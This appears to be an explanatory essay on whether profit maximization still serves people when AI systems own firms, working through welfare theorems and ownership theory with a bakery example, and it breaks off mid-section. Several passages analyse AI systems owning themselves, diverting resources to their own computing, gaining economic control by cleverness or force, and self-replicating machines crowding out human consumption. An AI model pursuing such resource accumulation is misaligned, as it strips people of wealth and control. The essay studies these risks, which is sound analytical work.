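# Does profit maximization serve people when the owners of firms are not human?

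## The argument that profit serves people, and the place of the owner in it

A firm's profit is what remains of its income after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. In a market economy, this remainder usually belongs to the firm's owners, who may spend it or leave it in the business. People have long disagreed about whether a firm that aims at profit also benefits society. One well-known defense holds that on the whole it does. This defense rests partly on the fact, often left unstated, that the owners of firms are human beings who use money for human purposes.

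The owners of firms are mostly human, but that could change. Charitable foundations already own companies, companies own shares in one another, and legal scholars have begun to write about software that would earn and keep money on its own account. Whether the argument that profit serves people still holds for such owners depends on which of its steps require a human owner.

### The argument, step by step

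The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known popular defense of profit maximization in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay in the New York Times. He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the people who own the business. The executive's job is to run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends profit on a social cause is spending other people's money, and those people could have given to the cause themselves.

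Friedman was arguing about the duties of executives, and he took much of the economics for granted. With the economics filled in, the optimist's argument runs like this:

1. Firms compete. A firm that can't cover its costs closes, so the firms that last are by and large the ones that look for profit.
2. A firm makes a profit by selling buyers something they want for more than it cost to make. Firms that look for profit therefore look for what buyers want.
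3. Whatever is left after the firm has paid everybody else goes to its owners.
4. The owners are people, and they spend the money on their own ends: groceries, a house, a daughter's education, a church.
5. So the search for profit serves people, both those who buy and those who own.

Economists have shown a related formal result, the first welfare theorem: under certain conditions, nobody can rearrange a competitive market outcome to benefit one consumer without harming another.

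The first step of the argument is a little weaker than it looks. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) assume that, unless some authority decrees otherwise, the type of organization that survives in a line of business is the one that delivers what customers demand at the lowest price while covering its costs. A firm can cover its costs without making the largest possible profit. Cooperatives and charities can do this too, so competition alone doesn't determine what kind of owner a surviving firm will have.

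People enter the argument twice, as buyers at step 2 and as owners at step 4. Nothing in the first three steps requires the owner to be human. If a machine owned the only bakery in a small town, the bakery would still have to sell bread that the townspeople wanted to eat. The machine's ownership would break step 4, and that would in turn weaken step 2, because owners are buyers too. A human owner spends the bakery's profit on things like shoes, while an AI system would spend it on things like electricity and chips. Firms would still supply what buyers want, but a growing share of the buying would have nothing to do with human wants.

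For most people today, the owner's entry probably matters less than a third one that the five steps leave out, which is work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence, puts US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and the share of GDP that pays for labor at around 60%. (The other 40% isn't all profit, since it also has to cover things like worn-out equipment.) Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. So wages fund most of the buying at step 2, and the owner's entry is smaller. That would change if AI took over most paid work. Kulveit and colleagues name capital ownership, along with government redistribution and universal basic income, as a way people could still gain from growth while labor's share of the economy fell toward zero.

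Competition also affects how buyers and owners split the gain. When it is strong, prices stay close to costs, so buyers get most of the gain and owners earn little more than an ordinary return on their money. When it is weak, profits are large and buyers have few alternatives. Who owns the firms therefore matters most in industries where step 2 protects people least.

### One bakery's accounts

Suppose the town's bakery belongs to the baker who founded it, and that its accounts for one year look like this.

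| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000,000 |
| Wages | 500,000 |
| Flour, energy and rent | 300,000 |
| Interest on a bank loan | 75,000 |
| Tax (a fifth of what remains) | 25,000 |
| Left over | 100,000 |
| Dividend to the baker | 60,000 |
| Kept for a new oven | 40,000 |

The baker's right to the 100,000 dollars is a *residual claim*, which is the right to what is left of a firm's income after it has paid workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Whoever holds it is the residual claimant. This claim is much riskier than the others. If sales fall by 5% while wages, supplies and interest stay the same, the tax drops to 15,000 and the baker is left with 60,000, a 40% fall in her profit. Fama and Jensen see an advantage in this arrangement, because when one group carries most of the uncertainty, everyone else can work on fixed promises that don't have to be rewritten each time the price of flour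 changes. The arrangement also gives the baker a reason to keep costs down, since she keeps most of every dollar she saves.

The 60,000 dollars is the firm's *payout*, the cash it passes to its owners. A company can make a payout as a dividend or as a share buyback, in which it purchases its own shares from whoever holds them. The 40,000 is *retained earnings*, profit that the firm keeps and reinvests. A new oven should raise later profits and the price the baker could get for the business, so she can still turn the 40,000 into spending money one day by drawing larger dividends or selling the business. If she could do neither, the retained earnings would never reach her.

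Accounts like these don't show who controls the bakery. The loan contract may oblige it to insure its ovens, and the employment contracts fix hours and pay, but no contract covers whether to open a second shop or give up white bread. *Control rights* are the power to decide what a firm does where contracts and law leave the matter open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a theory of when one firm should buy another, separates the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that it leaves out because listing everything would cost too much. It defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* gives a factory example: if the contract doesn't specify how fast the production line should run, the owner of the machines chooses the speed.

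In this literature, "residual" can refer to leftover money or leftover decisions, and the two are easy to mix up. Below, "residual claim" always refers to money and "control rights" refers to decisions. In a company, control rights are mostly votes for the board of directors.

### Who decides, who receives, who benefits

Henry Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. His reason for combining these rights is that people who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to make those earnings large. Investors usually hold both rights because that tends to be the cheapest arrangement overall. Ordinary ownership also includes a third element, which is that someone who receives money normally chooses what to do with it and so normally benefits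 from it.

The baker makes the decisions, receives the profit and benefits from it. In a large company with shares on the stock exchange, these roles start to be split between different people. Shareholders receive the profit, but managers and directors make most of the decisions. In Fama and Jensen's account, managers propose a course of action and carry it out, while the board approves it beforehand and monitors the results. Hansmann still counts the shareholders as the owners, even if they make little use of their votes, because they keep the formal right to elect the board.

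People can also receive a firm's profit and still be made worse off by how the firm earns it. A shareholder who lives downwind of the company's smelter, for example, receives a dividend but also breathes the fumes. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the standard view that shareholders are the residual owners and that directors should serve their interest in profit and a rising share price. On that view, a board that adopts AI to cut costs is doing its job, even where the savings come at the expense of employees. An employee who owned a few shares would gain as a shareholder, but would very likely lose more in wages than the shares brought in. So whether profit maximization serves people depends not only on whether the residual claimants are human, but also on how many there are and how much of the claim each one has.

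Recent writing on AI separates the three questions further. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which weighs several forms of legal status for AI, mentions a pilot scheme whose organizers gave money to a charity of Claude's "choosing". Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, took part in the decision, the charity received the money, and those the charity serves benefited. Claude could not have received the money itself, because it can't hold assets in its own name.

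*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company for AI agents that would hold property in its own name and have a human owner. The AI might make nearly all the company's decisions while the profit still went to a person. The paper adds that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay a well-performing AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. This would be a fixed reward for work, like the wages of the bakery's staff, and the human would keep the residual claim. Step 4 therefore fails when an AI owns a firm, but not when it only runs one.

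### Three kinds of owner that are not people

A *non-human claimant* is a holder of residual claims that is not a person. An ordinary parent company doesn't raise the problem. In an example from Hansmann, an airline sets up its hotel business as a separate company to get cheaper credit. The airline then holds the residual claim on the hotels, but their profit can pass through it to its own shareholders. The problem arises when the chain of claims never reaches a person, which can happen in three ways.

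An AI system might hold assets itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI with no owner, or none that anybody can identify, which earns enough to pay for its own servers and keep running indefinitely. If such a system bought the bakery, the yearly 60,000 dollars would be spent on computing. This is a thought experiment, and current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons able to own things, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes in discussing the law on close relationships between people and AI. An AI couldn't easily avoid this by using a company. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), it can't set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, and a company without members would be at best a temporary and uncertain solution. The law could change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026),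 a design for governing AI agents in real time, would refuse to register an agent that acts on its own behalf, but leaves open whether lawmakers should one day recognize such an agent as a person. Ownership may also depend on more than legal title, since Kulveit and colleagues write that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves".

An *ownerless entity* is a legal person in which nobody holds a residual claim. Unlike the self-funding AI, it is already familiar. Hansmann's example is Oxfam, the famine-relief charity. Donors give money to feed people in distant places and cannot check how their own contributions were used. If Oxfam had owners, they could keep money meant for food, and donors who expected that would stop giving. The *non-distribution constraint* addresses this problem by allowing a nonprofit to earn a surplus but not to pay it out to those who control it. Hansmann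 calls such organizations ownerless or, alternatively, self-owned.

An entity with no owner can itself own a business. Suppose the baker dies and leaves her shares to a foundation that pays for school meals. A foundation has assets and a written purpose but no shareholders. Its board now makes the decisions, the foundation receives the 60,000 dollars, and the town's children benefit. No human owns the foundation, but its beneficiaries are human, so step 4 still roughly holds in a different form. However, the children have no power of their own. They can't sell their position, and unless the charter says otherwise, they can't dismiss the board. They depend on the purpose the baker wrote down and on the board's loyalty to it.

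A founder can instead dedicate a foundation simply to continuing an established line of business, as founders did with the industrial foundations Hansmann describes in northern Europe. Such a foundation may do employees and customers a lot of good, but its profit has no human beneficiary unless the board chooses one. Friedman's essay only partly addresses this problem. He grants that people may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and says that its manager is then the agent of the individuals who established it, but he doesn't say whose agent the manager is a century later.

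The third way is for a company to hold its own shares, or for several companies to hold each other's in a closed loop. Suppose the bakery and the local flour mill each own all of the other's shares. If the bakery pays the mill a dividend of 60,000 dollars and the mill pays 60,000 back, no person is any richer. Since shares carry votes, each board also elects the other. Unlike a foundation, the loop has no written purpose that a court or a regulator might enforce, so its directors decide what it does. They may well decide to pay themselves high salaries, which would get some of the profit to people.

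*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) applies the idea to a whole economy, where dividends and interest that firms pay to one another cancel out. It predicts that firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms with no effective owner, or owned by other firms, because those can keep all their profits and grow. If that were right, human ownership would shrink without anyone choosing to end it. Hansmann explains part of how this could happen. A nonprofit can survive indefinitely on a zero net return on its own capital, and can grow on any positive return, because no investor is waiting to be paid. He also gives the main reason to doubt the prediction, which is that managers with no claim on the earnings have less reason to pursue them. He thinks this explains why most firms have owners, and the 2019 prediction needs an explanation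 of why this disadvantage would disappear.

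## The textbook economy in which households own every firm

Economists have an exact version of the optimist's argument, in which the claim that owners are people is written as one line of algebra. The model comes from Arrow and Debreu (1954). *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* proves that, under certain conditions, there are prices at which every market clears at once. The first welfare theorem concerns how good the outcome at those prices is.

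### Endowments and shares

The model has goods, firms and consumers. Each good is defined partly by its date and place, so bread today and bread next year are different goods. A firm chooses a production plan, which is a list of what it uses up and what it makes. Buying an oven now and selling bread for the next ten years is a single plan, and the firm's profit is what the whole plan earns. Firms therefore never have to choose between paying profit out and keeping it.

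Each consumer begins with an endowment, which is whatever they own before anybody trades, and with shares in the firms. Write θᵢⱼ for the part of firm j that belongs to consumer i. Arrow and Debreu assume that no share is negative and that, for each firm, the shares of all the consumers add up to one:

Σᵢ θᵢⱼ = 1 for every firm j

A consumer can then afford any bundle of goods that satisfies this budget constraint:

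p · xᵢ ≤ p · ωᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼ (p · yⱼ)

p is the list of prices, xᵢ is what consumer i consumes, ωᵢ is the endowment and yⱼ is firm j's plan. The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results. Outputs in a plan are positive and inputs are negative, so p · yⱼ is the firm's profit. Work counts as negative consumption, so a wage makes the left side smaller. A nurse who earns 40,000 dollars, sells a field for 10,000 and owns a tenth of a firm with a profit of 50,000 can buy goods worth 55,000.

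*Arrow_Debreu_Model*, a version of the theory written for a computer to check, explicitly assumes that households' shares in each firm sum to one. This condition is easy to overlook because it looks like bookkeeping.

In a competitive equilibrium, firms and consumers take prices as given. Each firm chooses its most profitable production plan, and each consumer chooses the best bundle of goods they can afford. Demand for a good never exceeds supply, and supply can exceed demand only if the good's price is zero.

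### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's one assumption about tastes is that, whatever bundle a consumer has, they would prefer some slightly different one. Under this assumption, every competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no possible rearrangement helps one consumer without harming another.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a rearrangement exists, and let x′ᵢ and y′ⱼ be its consumption and production.

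1. For a consumer who is better off, the new bundle must cost more than their income. Otherwise they would have bought it already.
2. For a consumer who is just as well off, the new bundle must cost at least their income. If it cost less, they could have afforded a nearby bundle that they liked better.
3. Adding up over all consumers, the new bundles together cost more than all incomes together: Σᵢ p · x′ᵢ > Σᵢ p · ωᵢ + Σⱼ (Σᵢ θᵢⱼ)(p · yⱼ).
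4. **The shares sum to one**, so the bracket Σᵢ θᵢⱼ drops out, and all incomes together equal the value of all endowments plus all profits: Σᵢ p · x′ᵢ > Σᵢ p · ωᵢ + Σⱼ p · yⱼ.
5. Every firm had already chosen its most profitable plan, so the plans y′ⱼ can't earn more. Hence Σᵢ p · x′ᵢ > Σᵢ p · ωᵢ + Σⱼ p · y′ⱼ.
6. But consumers can't consume more than the endowments and the new plans supply, so the left side can't be larger than the right. The supposed improvement is impossible.

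Profit maximization helps consumers in step 5. If every firm has picked the plan worth most at market prices, no other set of plans could have supplied goods worth more at those prices. Ownership enters in step 4, which requires very little. Wendner's lecture notes, *General Equilibrium and Welfare Properties*, allow any division of wealth, as long as consumers' wealth adds up to the value of all endowments and profits. One woman could hold every share while her neighbors barely got by, and the outcome would still be efficient, because helping them would make her worse off.

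### When the owner is not a person

The model allows an AI system that holds shares and spends its dividends on computing to be one of the consumers. Arrow and Debreu describe their consumers as "typically families or individuals but including also institutional consumers", and the theorem requires only that each consumer rank bundles consistently and always be able to use a little more of something. An AI system with consistent rankings that could always use another chip meets both conditions. The shares still sum to one and the proof still holds, but "efficient" now means that nobody can help one human or AI without harming another. An outcome in which the AI gets nearly everything can be efficient, since any transfer to people would leave the AI with less.

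If the AI's consumption has no value in itself, people's shares sum to less than one and the proof stops at step 4. Giving people the goods the AI bought would then help some of them and harm none. But the resources an AI uses to produce things for people, such as electricity, are a cost of production, like a baker's flour. People lose only what the AI spends beyond that, although it may be hard to draw the line for a system that spends money on improving itself.

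Economists who apply the model to AI usually assume that only people consume. In *AI and GE*, an answer to an exam question on the economics blog Bet On It, AI researchers patent a perfect substitute for human labor. Wages fall while the patent lasts, but human welfare rises overall because the AIs produce more and "only humans get to consume". The conclusion follows if only humans consume, but not if the AIs spend part of their earnings on themselves.

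Some shares might have no holder. Suppose people hold 80% of a firm that makes a profit of 100,000 dollars, and nobody holds the other 20%. The remaining 20,000 dollars of profit don't appear in any consumer's budget. Consumers spend everything they have, so goods worth 20,000 dollars go unsold at positive prices, which can't happen in equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu also use the condition on shares when they show that total spending matches the value of total supply. With some shares unheld, markets can clear only if the firm makes no profit or if somebody, most obviously the firm itself, spends the unclaimed part. A firm that buys for its own purposes is effectively a consumer, and whether people benefit depends on what it buys. Children benefit if the baker's foundation spends the money on school meals, but people get nothing if a firm buys computing only for its own growth. Real firms can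 also lend money they don't want to spend, but in a model that covers all dates, lending only delays their purchases.

### Owning firms and owning energy

The shares may matter less than all this suggests. If doubling every input doubles the output, which economists call constant returns to scale, firms in equilibrium make no profit. If a plan earned 10, doubling it would earn 20 and doubling it again would earn 40, so no plan would be the most profitable. The bakery's accounts can still look healthy, because the model treats the baker's hours and savings as inputs she sells to the firm, and her 100,000 dollars would be payment for those. Arrow and Debreu note that a firm may have something it can't sell on any market, such as a secret recipe. Its returns then diminish as it grows, and it can earn a profit in the model's sense, which is in effect the income from the recipe.

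In an economy with constant returns, firms make zero profit, so income goes to the owners of scarce inputs and a share in a firm is worth nothing by itself. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) starts from a simple economy of this kind. Firms use machines and electricity to make consumption goods and more machines. Consumers own the firms and the electricity, whose supply is fixed. The income from electricity therefore pays for everything people consume. If AI systems owned the electricity instead, people would consume nothing, even if they still owned every firm.

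A smaller example shows how much depends on the input. Ignoring wages for now, suppose an economy has 100 units of energy a year, and each unit can make one unit of either human goods, such as food and heating, or computing. Human goods and computing therefore have the same price. People own a share h of the energy and buy only human goods, while AI systems own the rest and buy only computing.

| Share of energy that people own (h) | Human goods | Computing | Human goods if all output is 20 times larger |
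|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 200 |

In an economy of fixed size, people lose one unit of goods for every unit of energy that passes to AI owners. If output grows by a factor of G, people consume more than before whenever their share is above 1/G. For example, if output grows from 100 to 2,000, they gain as long as they own more than a twentieth of the economy. With a tenth, they consume 200, twice what they consumed when they owned all of the smaller economy. But the other 1,800 units go to computing that no person uses, so people have much less than they could have had.

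The last column also holds only if growth reaches the goods people buy. Suppose AI research cuts the energy needed for computing to a twentieth but does nothing for farming and heating. People with a tenth of the energy can still make only 10 units of human goods with it.

Adding wages solves only part of the problem. If a machine can do a day's work with half a unit of energy, no employer needs to pay a person more than the price of half a unit for that day, and someone who owned no energy would have to live on that. The textbook model partly assumes the problem away. Arrow and Debreu write that an equilibrium requires each person to have some asset or kind of labor that commands a positive price. They also exclude from each consumer's options any bundle too small to keep them alive, and assume that each consumer could live on what they start with. These assumptions were reasonable in 1954,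 but they mean that the theorem doesn't cover an economy in which some people own nothing and can't sell their work.

Korinek (2018), in the slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, generalizes this picture to an economy where people and machines both work and both absorb part of the output. That output is made from their labor and a factor that nobody can increase, such as land or energy. Machines compete with people for resources when they aren't very productive, but when they are more productive, each side can support more of the other, much as in the last column of the table. How the two sides divide the output depends on who commands the resources. Within a system of property rights, machines could gain ground because they own something to begin with, are more productive, or are more patient and save more. They could also do so through cleverness or force. Korinek thinks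 that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible", and adds that machines needn't be conscious to absorb resources.

He traces the danger to the scarcity of the fixed factor. His three remedies are to reserve certain property rights for humans, guarantee a subsistence income, and try to steer technology. In the energy example, the first would set a legal minimum for h. He suggests that a falling labor share and rising land prices in Silicon Valley may already reflect the rise of machines, though both have other possible explanations.

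### Whose wants weigh how much

If the AI owners count as consumers, all three rows of the table are efficient, so efficiency doesn't help choose between them. Ownership determines which row the market reaches. Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra satisfaction they get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich person gets the larger weight.

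Suppose that people and AI owners each get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what they consume, so that each doubling adds the same amount. One more unit is then worth 1/income to each side, and the weight, which is the inverse, is simply income. When people own a tenth of the energy, the planner would maximize

0.1 × log(human goods) + 0.9 × log(computing)

and would choose 10 units of human goods and 90 of computing, which is the last row of the table. In other words, the market outcome is the one that somebody would choose if they cared nine times as much about the AI owners as about humanity.

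Negishi wanted a new proof that an equilibrium exists. For any set of weights, there is a best outcome and a set of prices that goes with it. At those prices, some people will consume more than their income covers and others less, but he showed that some set of weights makes everyone's spending equal their income. Income includes each person's share of each firm's profit, so those shares affect the weights when profits aren't zero.

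The same is true when every owner is human. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note on Negishi's paper, points out that the people who need goods least get the greatest weight. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* gives the principle as "one dollar one vote", which is exactly right only for some measures of satisfaction, such as the logarithm above. The weights also depend on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which is difficult between two people and perhaps meaningless between a person and an AI, so they shouldn't be read as a moral judgment. Still, they correct the common idea that markets serve people equally, because people without money barely count in the market's sum and a nonhuman owner counts according to its wealth.

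### Perrier's theorem for economies with AI agents

Until recently, the theorem didn't specify which consumers count. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates it to make that choice explicit. Humans count automatically, and a rule sorts each non-human entity into one of four groups before any trading. Tools, such as ordinary machines, have no welfare. Delegates choose on behalf of somebody else and don't count. "Agents" count because they act as self-directed decision-makers in the economy, and "welfare subjects" count because of something like consciousness. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system belongs in the last two groups, and notes that an AI may be strategically very capable and still not count. Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on how the rule sorts these entities.

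A delegate, such as an AI assistant that shops for a person, has no separate entry in the accounts. The goods it buys and any costs it causes go into the person's budget, so the accounts neither miss those costs nor count them twice. The assistant's objective may differ from the person's welfare, perhaps because the developer trained it on imperfect feedback. In that case, Perrier requires a charge on the assistant's choices large enough that it picks only what the person would also have picked. The proof is then the six-step argument above, applied to a longer list of goods.

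That requirement concedes a great deal. It covers AI shoppers only where they end up doing as well as a perfectly informed shopper would. The other conditions are also demanding:

- Every right that affects anyone's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation.
- Buyers can verify the origin, quality and alignment of what they buy.
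- Everyone takes prices as given, which seems doubtful for an AI owner with nine tenths of the energy.

Perrier presents the list partly as a way to diagnose a failing market by finding which condition is broken and needs repair. The list is more convincing for this purpose than as a prediction that such markets will be efficient.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that when AI shoppers make mistakes, each person gets a worse bundle than they could have had, and prices may also stop reflecting what people want. The damage to prices disappears in large markets if the mistakes are independent and cancel out. It remains if many AI shoppers share a bias, for example toward one marketplace, as copies of the same model might. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Dai and Koh in which AI shoppers' errors push prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better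 off despite the mistakes.

Perrier's version doesn't explain ownership. It has no profit shares and sets each consumer's budget equal to the value of what they consume in equilibrium, so it doesn't explain why people have the wealth they have. The four groups also have no natural place for a rich AI that spends money on its own goals but doesn't count. It can't be a delegate, because every delegate works for someone who counts. If it were classified as a tool, Perrier's rules would hold its consumption fixed in every comparison, and the goods it took from people would never show up as waste. So an outcome can be efficient under the theorem while the question of who should own the energy remains open.

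Redistribution could solve this problem. By the second welfare theorem, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way, provided that preferences and technology are well behaved. In the energy example, moving 40 units from AI owners to people takes the economy from the third row to the second without anyone fixing a price. A sequel by Perrier (2026) lists what this requires when AI agents are consumers, including stable rules on who counts and limits on how AI systems may modify themselves. It gives each agent a welfare weight between 0 and 1, but the efficiency test depends only on whether the weight is above zero. An AI with a weight of 0.01 could therefore block a change as effectively as a person with a weight of 1. An AI that can copy itself makes this worse, because it isn't clear how many consumers the copies count as.

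### Human owners and machines that build machines

Human ownership may not be enough either, as Ely and Szentes show when they add AI to their simple economy. Software now decides how a machine divides its output between consumption goods and new machines, which carry the same software. Occasionally a small coding error produces a machine that builds slightly too many machines. These machines spread, as organisms with more offspring do.

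If buyers could read the code perfectly, the faulty machines would sell at a discount, so firms would have a reason to use fewer of them and they would die out. Ely and Szentes assume instead that buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance. A small error hardly shows in the signal, so the price hardly falls. A smaller error also gives a machine less of an advantage in spreading, but the discount shrinks much faster than the advantage. However precise the signal, some errors are small enough that the advantage outweighs the discount. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines and human consumption is zero. People still own every firm and all the electricity, and every firm still maximizes its profit. Step 4 of the proof holds, but the theorem fails because the price of a machine no longer reflects what it does.

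The result is extreme, and it comes from a very simple model. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests allowing richer contracts between people and machines. It also suggests dropping constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for the machines to keep reproducing. Both suggestions seem fair. Real owners can respond to more than prices, and would presumably notice that their firms were moving away from selling to people long before bread production ended. It is less clear whether they could do much about it one firm at a time, because no firm would earn more by going back to bread at the equilibrium prices.

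## The investor-owned company: why investors hold the residual claim

Arrow and Debreu assumed that consumers own the shares in every firm, so they didn't have to explain why the right to profit usually goes to investors rather than to workers, customers or suppliers. Economists took up that question mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, and their answers involve incentives, risk and the cost of writing contracts. Suppose the baker's business has grown into a chain of shops, and she is about to sell shares to investors, who will elect the board and receive the profit. Each reason for giving investors these rights assumes something about the owner, but few assume that the owner is a person.

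### A watcher who keeps the surplus

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the number of crates loaded how hard each man lifted. If they split the pay equally, a man who slacks gets all the benefit of resting but bears only half of the lost pay. A third person could watch them and dismiss anyone who slacks, but the watcher could slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to pay the lifters fixed wages and give the watcher the residual claim. The watcher then has a reason to watch carefully, because he keeps any gain from better lifting.

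This argument applies only if the watcher would otherwise slack and responds to money. An AI system that wanted money for its own goals might well meet both conditions. If an AI system watched carefully without any reward, the argument would no longer determine who should have the surplus, and the lifters could keep it themselves.

Alchian and Demsetz's reason explains the baker's residual claim better than it explains that of the investors who are about to replace her. A fund's employees do whatever watching it does, usually for a salary or a fee, while the gains go mostly to the people who invested in it. Small shareholders also receive gains without doing the watching, since someone with forty shares in a bakery chain doesn't check the ovens.

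### The cost of letting someone else run the firm

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) examines what happens when the person who runs a firm keeps only part of the surplus. Suppose the baker would enjoy a grander office, which would cost the firm 10,000 dollars a year and be worth 4,000 to her. While she owns the whole firm, she pays all 10,000 dollars, so she does without it. After she sells 70% of the shares, the office costs her only 3,000 dollars in lost profit, so she takes it, even though the firm spends 10,000 dollars on something worth 4,000 to her.

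Investors anticipate this and will pay less for the shares, so the baker bears the expected loss when she sells. That gives her a reason to accept an auditor, or a board that can overrule her. *Agency costs* are the cost of such safeguards plus the loss that remains because, in Fama and Jensen's restatement of the idea, full enforcement would cost more than it was worth.

If an AI system owned and ran a firm by itself, this kind of agency cost would be zero, as it was for the baker when she owned everything. Agency costs measure how well a firm serves its owner, so low agency costs are good for people only if the owner is a person or works for people.

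Fama and Jensen explain why firms accept these costs. When only decision-makers may hold the residual claim, a firm has to choose them for their wealth and willingness to bear risk as well as their skill, and they end up with too much of their money in one place. Suppose a bakery has an even chance of making 200,000 dollars or nothing in a year. Its sole owner expects 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100,000. An investor who owns 1 percent of each of 100 such bakeries expects the same 100,000, but with a standard deviation of only 10,000 if the bakeries' profits are independent. They wouldn't be entirely independent, since flour prices affect all bakeries. The sole owner may turn down a risky new oven that would make bread cheaper, while the investor would approve it.

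In a small firm, one or two people have most of the knowledge that matters, and Fama and Jensen think it is more efficient to let them own the firm and make all the decisions. In a large firm, that knowledge is spread among many people, so the firm does better to leave decisions to them, have a board oversee them, and sell the residual claim to outsiders. Outsiders need no other role in the firm and can sell their shares to anybody.

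Funds are very good at spreading risk and already spread much of it. When Friedman wrote his 1970 essay, households owned 80% of publicly traded shares and institutions 16%, according to Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. By the time they wrote, households owned 27% and institutions 60%. Most of these institutions hold shares on behalf of people, although how much profit reaches those people also depends on payout.

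An AI system with enough money could bear risk too, perhaps for a lower return than people would accept. Risk is hard on people because a bad year leaves them less to live on. An AI system that didn't mind bad years would pay more for risky shares than people would, and could end up owning many of them. The people who sold would get a good price and the bakery's workers would keep their fixed wages, but the extra return that investors normally earn for taking risks would go to the AI.

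### Control where the contract runs out

Shareholders receive control rights as well as profit. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, by Grossman and Hart (1986), offers a theory of who should hold those rights. Suppose the chain wants a special flour, and the mill would have to spend 50,000 dollars on rollers that no other customer needs. No contract can settle the price for every future harvest. Once the mill has bought the rollers, the chain can demand a discount, so a miller who expects this may never buy them.

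If the miller owned the chain, nobody could squeeze her this way. But the baker would have less reason to work on new recipes, because the miller could take most of the gain. In Grossman and Hart's theory, ownership does the most good when the side whose investment matters more has it. Investors have a similar worry, because they can't easily get their money back once the chain has spent it on ovens. Their votes give them some protection.

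An AI system or a fund that supplied the money would need the same protection and could use the votes in the same way. It is less clear how the theory applies to an AI system that supplies skill. Ownership encourages people to invest in a firm because they would hold back if they expected somebody else to take the gain. If the AI would do the same work anyway, owning the firm would not change its effort.

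### Hansmann's rule

Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) combines most of these considerations in a single sum. It calls everyone who buys from a firm or supplies it with something, including money, a *patron* of the firm. Patrons can deal with the firm by contract or by owning it, and both are costly. Contracts work badly when the firm has market power, when one side can't easily leave, or when one side knows much more than the other. A review of the book counts at least six sources of contracting costs. Owners have to bear risk, monitor managers and reach decisions together. Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to the class of patrons for which the sum of its own ownership costs and every other class's contracting costs is lowest.

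Here are invented figures for the bakery chain, in thousands of dollars a year. For simplicity, a class's contracting costs in this example are the same whoever the owner is.

| Class of patron | Cost of contracting | Cost of owning | Total if this class owns the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 70 | 25 | 85 |
| Workers | 30 | 35 | 135 |
| Customers | 20 | 60 | 170 |
| Suppliers | 10 | 45 | 165 |

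If investors own the bakery chain, the total is their own 25 plus the costs of contracting with workers (30), customers (20) and suppliers (10), or 85. Investors are the lowest-cost owners largely because contracting with them would be so expensive. If the chain raised all its money through loans, whoever controlled it could gamble with the lenders' money or pay themselves too much. Customers would make poor owners, because someone who buys two loaves a week won't read the accounts. In some industries the figures differ, and workers or customers do own the firm.

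Suppose the owner were an outsider with no other dealings with the chain. The outsider's own costs might be only 20, but all four classes would now have to contract, at a cost of 130, for a total of 150. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a blog post about Hansmann's theory, quotes him as saying that such firms are feasible but rare and probably quite inefficient. This is a weak objection to ownership by AI, because an AI system that bought the baker's shares would be supplying capital, which makes it an investor. It might even be a cheaper owner than a crowd of human investors, since it would have no co-owners to disagree with and could read every invoice.

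The rule could also favor an AI supplier. Suppose the chain replaces most of its staff with software agents from a single supplier and can't easily switch to another. The workers' contracting cost falls from 30 to 5, while the suppliers' rises from 10 to 100. Investor ownership now costs 150 in total (25 + 5 + 20 + 100), and supplier ownership costs 140 (45 + 70 + 5 + 20). The profit can still reach people if the supplier is a company with human shareholders. But if the supplier is an AI system acting for itself, the residual claim would go to a non-human under Hansmann's rule, because the rule minimizes total costs regardless of who bears them or who receives the surplus.

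### When the share price rises and the shareholder loses

None of these reasons for investor ownership requires a human investor. Human owners might still make a difference if they wanted something from firms besides money.

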